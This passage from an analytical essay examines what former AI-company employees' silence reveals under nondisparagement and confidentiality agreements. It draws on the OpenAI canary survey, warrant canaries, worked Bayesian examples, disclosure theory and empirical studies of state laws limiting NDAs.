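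If Mara goes to a journalist, she loses all of these protections. The company could sue her for breach of contract, and she would have to persuade a court that public policy excuses the breach. Gitau and colleagues suggest protecting public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. Their proposal resembles the fourth request in the 2024 letter. They acknowledge that direct protection for going to the public would be unprecedented in the United States.

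Mara can still talk about public documents. She may tell a journalist that the company promised a biological weapons test in its framework and that its report on the new model does not describe one. If she adds that she used to run those tests, the company may accuse her of implicitly confirming that it skipped this one, so a careful lawyer would want her to discuss only the documents. The journalist can then ask the company whether it ran the test. Under SB 53, a large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it followed its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Falsely claiming to have run the test would expose the company to a second penalty, but it may decline to comment.

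## What a former employee's silence shows

Most people who leave an AI company never say anything about it in public. Some have promised not to criticise it, some don't want the trouble, and others have no complaint, but outsiders can't tell these groups apart.

### The canary survey

On 30 May 2024, eight days after OpenAI announced that it was releasing former staff from nondisparagement terms, a LessWrong user called aysja published *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an attempt to identify which former staff were free of those terms. Aysja and others compiled a spreadsheet, which they described as incomplete, of people who had left the company and where they now worked. They also looked for public statements about the exit agreement and invited anyone who was free of it to say so in a comment or an email.

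They estimated that more than 500 people might have signed. Five people had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them, and seven had reported that the terms did not bind them. The seven included Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign, and Evan Hubinger, Gretchen Krueger and Cullen O'Keefe, who had either refused or never received the agreement. At most twelve people, then, had said whether the terms still bound them, compared with the more than 500 who might have signed.

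The figure of 500 is a guess by the compilers, who had not seen 500 signed agreements but reasoned that most people would sign when millions of dollars were at stake. Some replies suggest that the true number was lower. One former employee had left before any equity vested and had never been under a nondisparagement agreement with the company.

The compilers worried most about people who now judged AI companies for a living. The original wording of *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, as quoted by a commenter, counted at least 12 listed people working in AI policy and 6 in safety evaluations. The senior people it named included Paul Christiano, then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung, then chief technology officer of the British institute. It offered no evidence that either had signed a nondisparagement agreement. They were listed because they had worked at OpenAI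 and had not said whether they were free to criticize it.

Geoffrey Irving of the UK institute, Chris Painter of METR and Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute for Public Service then reported that they had not signed, and the compilers removed their names. They also removed METR's Beth Barnes, whom OpenAI had recently released from her agreement. The post had named at least nine senior people, of whom three said they had not signed, one had signed and five had not answered. The worry had some basis, since Barnes had been leading research at an organisation that evaluates AI models while under a promise not to disparage a company that makes them.

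Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher whom the company had also released from his agreement, objected to parts of the post. He thought the compilers had misread the non-interference clause as a ban on anything that might hurt OpenAI's business. They added his objection to the post and said they were not confident he was wrong. He also argued that people in policy and evaluation jobs already avoid attacking individual companies, to look impartial, so the clause would make little difference to them. Another participant replied that such a person may one day feel compelled to speak, and that a hidden reason to stay silent would then matter a great deal.

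Hilton's argument is sound for routine work, because an evaluator's report on a model is unlikely to count as disparagement, even if the scores are bad. But the people who rely on the evaluator cannot check whether the clause affected her choice of tests or the wording of her conclusions, and the secrecy term stopped her from telling them that the clause existed.

The participants also disagreed about how much to blame individuals. One proposed a strict test, under which critics should show that someone trusted to judge OpenAI had said something bland about it while knowing of something bad, and had kept quiet because of the nondisparagement clause rather than ordinary confidentiality. Hardly any case could pass. For example, a former employee who knows of a bad test result learned of it at work, so the confidentiality clause covers it too.

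### Canary statements

The survey took its name from *warrant canaries*. US intelligence agencies can make a telecommunications company hand over customers' data and forbid it to disclose the demand. Some companies therefore posted a notice that they had never received one. If a demand arrived, they could take the notice down, and readers would infer that the company had received a demand.

A canary statement applies the same idea to contracts. While Mara still works at the company, she writes on her website, "I am not bound by any agreement that I have to keep secret (June 2026)." If she later agrees to a clause she must keep secret, she deletes the sentence.

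The survey required less than this. Hardly anyone at OpenAI had posted a statement in advance, so there was almost nothing to delete. The compilers hoped that if enough people who were free to speak said so, the silence of the others would be noticeable.

Warrant canaries rely on the US government's limited power to compel speech, particularly false speech. Private contracts do not have that limit. One commenter on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* found nothing to stop a contract from requiring a statement that both sides know is untrue, although a court might refuse to enforce it on public policy grounds. A company that expected canary statements could therefore write a severance agreement that required Mara to leave hers in place. OpenAI's exit agreement did not go that far, but it forbade disclosing its terms "directly or indirectly", and a lawyer might call deleting the statement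 an indirect disclosure. The commenter found such a lawsuit hard to imagine, because a sentence can be missing for many reasons.

That ambiguity protects Mara but weakens the signal, because the notice might have disappeared when she redesigned her website. A notice unchanged since 2024 may also be out of date, which is a reason to date it and renew it every year.

A statement that Mara has signed no NDA would almost certainly be false, because nearly everyone who has worked in technology has accepted a confidentiality clause. A statement that she has signed nothing *secret* could be true even if she had openly promised never to criticise her employer. Some of Google DeepMind's London staff may be in that position, since no report describes their lifetime ban as concealed. A useful statement would say that no contract stops her from criticising the company or from mentioning any promise not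 to.

### Silence about the company and silence about the contract

A former employee who says nothing may be withholding her opinion of the company, or whether she has promised not to criticise it. Outsiders should treat these omissions differently.

A former employee who criticises the company has to form a judgement, defend it in public and perhaps lose friends. Saying that she is free to criticise it takes only one line, which reveals no secret and accuses nobody. *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* repeats Cullen O'Keefe's statement that he was "not under any non-disparagement obligations to OpenAI". If former employees without such obligations usually said so, not saying so would be a strong sign of being bound by them.

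How strong depends on how many free people bother. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that Mara is still bound, and that bound people never claim to be free. If 90 per cent of free people say so when asked, her silence raises the chance that she is bound to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 71%.

If only 2 per cent of free people say so, her silence leaves the chance at about 20 per cent, where it started.

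The response to the survey was closer to the second case. Kelsey Piper of Vox wrote in the comments that she was confident OpenAI had released most people. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to beforehand later told her they were free, and she could see nothing they had in common that would have led OpenAI to choose them. She had heard from nobody who was left out. This is better evidence than several hundred people not commenting in the thread, because anyone left out could have messaged her anonymously.

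Piper gave two exceptions. People who had signed before 2019 did not reliably get the email, but they could get a release by asking. The other exception was people with mutual clauses. She said, without explaining how she knew, that they included Ilya Sutskever and probably Anthropic's leaders.

So most of the former employees who stayed silent had probably been released from their nondisparagement clauses, and their reasons for not saying so were often innocent. The oddest reason came from someone who had worked at OpenAI in 2017. The email released this person from the nondisparagement clause but did not mention the promise to keep the agreement secret, so even saying "OpenAI has released me" seemed to be forbidden. The former employee wrote to HR for permission, got it, and then commented. People who left later had less reason to worry, because some of their emails stated that OpenAI "does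 not intend to enforce the Agreement" at all.

Hilton suggested other reasons for staying silent. Some people still had legal doubts or feared retaliation, some were taking their time over what to say, and many did not want to be linked to a controversy. Others had never planned to criticise OpenAI and did not think their position was important. Some people may also not have seen the post, or may never have signed and not realised that anyone was wondering.

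A former employee who is now an evaluator or a regulator has less excuse for not saying whether a contract restricts her, because other people need to trust her independence. Her silence is still only weak evidence that she is bound, but it is a good reason to ask her directly.

### How much silence should change an outsider's mind

A former employee's silence is evidence that the company has a clean record only if an employee with a concern would have been noticeably more likely to speak than one without. A contract that discourages speaking can weaken that inference.

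Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a former employee has a serious concern she has not disclosed. People without one stay silent 99 per cent of the time, and the rest complain anyway, perhaps because of a grudge. A person with a concern who is still bound stays silent 98 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a silent person has a concern:

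(0.30 × 0.98) / (0.30 × 0.98 + 0.70 × 0.99) ≈ 29.8%.

The outsider has learned almost nothing. Now suppose that the company has released her, and that released people with a concern stay silent 70 per cent of the time:

(0.30 × 0.70) / (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.99) ≈ 23%.

This change is real but small, because most people with a concern still keep it to themselves. The table also covers the case in which the outsider thinks the former employee is equally likely to be bound or free, and shows what the outsider could learn from public criticism.

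| What the outsider knows | Chance of a concern if she is silent | Chance of a concern if she criticises |
|---|---|---|
| She is bound | 29.8% | 46% |
| She is bound or free, with equal chances | 26.7% | 87% |
| She is free | 23.3% | 93% |

Criticism shifts the estimate much further than silence does, so one former employee who speaks can outweigh many who don't. The 46 per cent looks low because the example assumes that the clause doesn't deter people with only a grudge, but someone who speaks despite a large penalty usually has a serious concern. If the clause cut the chance that someone with only a grudge would speak from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, criticism from a bound person would raise the estimate to about 90 per cent.

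Silence is stronger evidence when many people share it. Ten released people who worked on the same testing team might either all have the concern or all lack it. If each decides independently whether to speak, all ten would stay silent about 3 per cent of the time with a concern and about 90 per cent of the time without one. Their silence would then cut the chance that they have the concern from 30 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

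But former colleagues often don't decide independently. They may have the same lawyer, be waiting for the same share sale, or have agreed to leave the matter alone. If all ten always make the same choice, their silence is no more informative than one person's, and the chance of a concern is still 23 per cent. The real situation is usually somewhere between full independence and a single shared choice, though not necessarily halfway. If an outsider thinks the ten are equally likely to have decided separately or as one, the chance of a concern is 14 per cent, more than ten times the figure she would get by assuming independence.

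If the ten are still bound, the chance is about 28 per cent given that all of them stay silent, even if each decides independently. Counting quiet former employees therefore can't replace knowing what they signed.

A refusal to answer a direct question differs from ordinary silence, because a contented person can easily say that nothing was wrong. William Saunders, a member of OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in February 2024. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, a roundup of departures from the company, he posted about leaving without giving a reason and answered "no comment" when somebody asked why. If, for example, 40 per cent of people without a concern would decline to answer and 90 per cent of people with one would, a "no comment" would raise the chance of a concern from an assumed 30 per cent to 49 per cent.

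Saunders did turn out to have concerns. He signed the Right to Warn letter in June that year, after less than four months of silence. One case cannot show how often "no comment" conceals something, and the answer is worthless as evidence if a person gives it to every question about every employer.

### Why economists expect silence to mean bad news

Economic theory has a result in which a seller's silence reveals everything the seller knows. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, that the seller has counted them, and that the seller can't lie on the label because anyone can open the box later. If the label is blank, buyers should assume that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have gained by writing "at least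 three". A label that promises at least six means exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven. The seller expects buyers to reason this way and so discloses the true number.

In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom reaches the same conclusion for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but not misstate them. The buyer's best policy is to assume that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

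The argument works in stages, and it fits silence about contracts quite well. Suppose five former employees apply to work at an institute that evaluates AI models. If the institute could read all their contracts, it would score their independence at 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0. If nobody discloses their contract, it can only assume the average, 50. The applicants at 100 and 75 gain by showing their contracts, so they do. The average of the other three is 25, so the applicant at 50 now gains by disclosing as well. The average of the last two is 12.5, so the applicant at 25 discloses too. Only the applicant at 0 stays silent, and the institute can infer that score from the silence.

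Now suppose disclosing loses each applicant the equivalent of 30 points, because she has to pay a lawyer or risk breaking a secrecy term. The applicants at 100 and 75 still disclose. The one at 50 stays silent, because disclosing would leave her with 20 points, while silence gets her 25, the average of the three silent applicants. The silent group now contains a fairly independent person and a wholly compromised one, and the institute can't tell them apart. Milgrom noted that his result assumes costless communication.

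The argument also assumes that the observer knows who has information. In Grossman's model, buyers are sure that the seller has counted the apples in the box. If some sellers never count, a blank label may mean only that this seller didn't. Outsiders seldom know which former employees of an AI company saw the results of a dangerous-capability test. Someone who worked on payroll has no results to withhold, and neither does an engineer who left the year before the test. Milgrom acknowledged this problem too. In his model, the buyer can in effect verify the claim "I have reported everything I know", but a former employee has no way to prove it.

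Another difficulty is that the theory describes someone who wants to be thought well of. That fits Mara's silence about her contract, because she would like the institute to trust her, but it fits her silence about the company less well, because any bad news is about somebody else. If she still holds shares, she does have a financial motive to share good news about the company. But her confidentiality clause bars her from revealing a reassuring test result as well as an alarming one, so outsiders cannot infer from her silence that the result was bad. A nondisparagement clause bars only the alarming one. If it were her only restriction, and she still never said anything good about the company's safety work when reporters asked, outsiders would have some reason to suspect that the news was bad.

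The theory is more useful for judging the company itself. Milgrom also considers a salesman who can present only a limited number of facts. He chooses the most favourable, so the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one he presents. Readers of a developer's safety report can reason the same way. If the company ran twenty tests and chose to describe five, they should assume the other fifteen went no better than the worst of the five, unless the company has a good reason for leaving them out.

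Real people are less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. *When Public Signals Backfire*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, examines how a public signal related to the hidden information affects disclosure when observers are partly naive. In a laboratory experiment, people disclosed less when the signal was more favourable, and observers interpreted silence more generously. The signal could leave observers knowing less than they would have known without it. OpenAI's announcement of May 2024 may have had a similar effect. Once the public knew that the company was releasing former staff from nondisparagement terms, those released had less reason to say so, and anyone left out became harder to notice. The experiment did not involve employment contracts, so this is an analogy.

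### What happened when the law freed people to speak

We cannot tell from theory how much unfavourable information these contracts hold back. The best measurement comes from the Glassdoor study of reviews by ordinary workers, which found that the average employer rating fell by about 6 per cent after three states limited what NDAs could conceal. The study's design matters because ratings might have fallen for other reasons.

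*Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022), an earlier draft of the study, describes how the laws differed. California's took effect in January 2019, named nondisparagement agreements, covered any unlawful act at work and applied to contracts people had already signed. New Jersey's took effect in March 2019 and covered only discrimination, retaliation and harassment. Illinois's took effect in January 2020 and applied only to new contracts in which the worker had not bargained for something in return.

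The states that loosened NDAs also passed other measures against harassment, such as new training, which might have changed workplaces too. To separate the effects, the economists relied on NDAs being more common in some industries than in others. In a survey of 33,000 workers by the pay website Payscale, 41 per cent of those in construction and 70 per cent of those in professional, scientific and technical services reported being under an NDA. Loosening NDAs should change reviews more where more people have signed them, whereas harassment training should affect every industry.

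The economists used a method called triple differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ratings in the three states fell by 0.10 stars in an industry with many NDAs and by 0.03 in one with few, a gap of 0.07. If the gap between those industries in other states was 0.01 over the same period, the economists would attribute the remaining 0.06 to the laws.

The draft covers about 3.7 million reviews from 2015 to mid-2021. After the laws, ratings fell by about 0.16 stars from an average of roughly 3.5. One-star reviews became 16 per cent more common and five-star reviews 14.5 per cent less common. Workers who left reviews both before and after the laws gave lower marks afterwards, so a change in who was writing does not explain the whole drop. But first-time reviewers made up 91 per cent of the sample and accounted for most of the result. Before the laws, industries with more NDAs also had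 better ratings, which an outsider might have read as a sign of happier staff.

Among reviews of three stars or fewer, the share in which the writer hid their job title fell by about 23 per cent. Sexual harassment complaints to the EEOC rose by 26 per cent, but that comparison could not separate industries, and complaints from women were already rising. Increased news coverage of NDAs accounted for 20 to 30 per cent of the effects on ratings and hidden job titles.

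In the final version, published in 2026, Sockin and colleagues report slightly larger effects on ratings. The Upjohn Institute reports that reviewers also became 6 per cent more likely to offer advice to management.

The results also suggest that the earlier silence hid only a limited amount. Ratings fell from about 3.5 stars to 3.3, which leaves most employers looking much as they did before, and far from every quiet employee was hiding a scandal.

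The AI cases differ from the Glassdoor evidence in ways that could make the effect of lifting restrictions larger or smaller. Glassdoor reviewers were already anonymous, so the contracts probably restrained them less than they would restrain a well-known researcher who speaks under her own name. Companies have still brought more than 100 lawsuits to make Glassdoor identify reviewers, but most failed. The state laws, however, made the restrictions unenforceable and prohibited retaliation, which is more protection than a company's email offers. A former AI employee who trusts that email less than a statute may stay silent for longer.

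A former employee may also forget an NDA, speak, and then retract what she said. The draft mentions Pariss Athena, who spoke on a podcast about the racism she had experienced as an intern at a large technology company. Almost as soon as the episode came out, she remembered her NDA and asked the host to remove it. Anyone looking for the episode a week later would have found nothing and had no idea why.

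Two other studies suggest that the complaints that emerge when laws loosen these restrictions are more than grumbling. Holstead and colleagues found that news articles published after such laws were more negative and moved share prices more, which implies that investors learned something new. In an early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that workplace safety and other conditions improved after states limited NDAs, and that employers filled vacancies faster. If that result holds up, managers had known about problems but fixed them only once their staff could talk.

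### Why people stay silent after a release

Beth Barnes gave the fullest account of why a former employee might still say little after being released from an agreement. She said money had not influenced her. She had sold her OpenAI equity in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work, and was fairly sure it had never occurred to her that the company could take it back. But she thought signing the agreement probably had affected her, because she wanted a reputation for keeping her promises so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information. An evaluator needs that trust to get access to unreleased models.

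Barnes ranked confidentiality agreements among the strongest deterrents to criticism. A former employee released from a nondisparagement clause who can give her opinion but not the evidence for it may decide that the opinion isn't worth giving.

Former employees may also stay silent because they worry about their careers. Barnes said that even without a contract, a company can be less keen to collaborate with a critic on research, apply its confidentiality rules to her more strictly, or make life harder for her friends who still work there. The field is small, so a researcher who leaves one developer will often want to work at another, or with one. *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* argues that confidentiality agreements can restrict job changes as much as noncompete agreements do. A new employer may also hesitate to hire someone who has publicly criticised a previous employer.

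Some former employees stay silent because they prefer another role. Barnes mentioned a general wish to be researchers and neutral experts rather than campaigners. She also wrote that many researchers, including herself, had shared honest criticism only with small numbers of people they trusted. People who are silent in public can therefore be frank in private, and journalists who ask for background interviews may learn more than those who read former employees' posts.

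Loyalty is harder to document because people seldom announce it. Hilton wrote that most people are not inclined to disparage a former employer anyway. They may like their old colleagues, believe in the company's aims, or think they can do more good by staying on friendly terms with its managers.

Former employees may also stay silent because they hold unsold shares. Kokotajlo's equity made up 85 per cent of his family's net worth, according to *OpenAI Exodus*. People with that much at stake who did sign a nondisparagement agreement would have had a strong incentive to keep quiet until they could sell. But some people speak out despite a financial stake, as Todor Markov did in his declaration against Altman.

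Former employees may still fear a lawsuit if the company has released them only informally. A participant in the discussion *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* hoped that a free, public legal analysis showing the contracts to be unenforceable would make people more willing to speak. Another thought that former OpenAI staff could afford their own lawyers. That is true of long-serving staff with millions in equity, but less so of someone who left after six months. Good legal advice also does not help a person who wants a quiet life and would rather not test whether the contract is enforceable.

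Finally, many former employees have nothing to report. AI companies employ recruiters, designers and accountants, and plenty of researchers never work on safety testing. Others know how the company handles safety and think it does a good job. An outsider who attributes every silence to contracts or money overlooks these people and could never discover that a company was behaving well.

Silence would be more informative if speaking were less risky. Barnes supported an idea she credited to Paul Christiano, in which a company marks particular statements in its public documents and lets employees attach anonymous caveats or contradictions, which the company must display beside them. She thought it would suit promises to pause development until certain safeguards are in place. In the earlier invented example, if a person with a concern would add a caveat 80 per cent of the time, a marked promise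 with no caveat from her would cut the chance that she had a concern from 30 per cent to 8 per cent. The scheme would work only if staff believed that the company could not identify them, which is hard to guarantee when only four people know whether a test took place.
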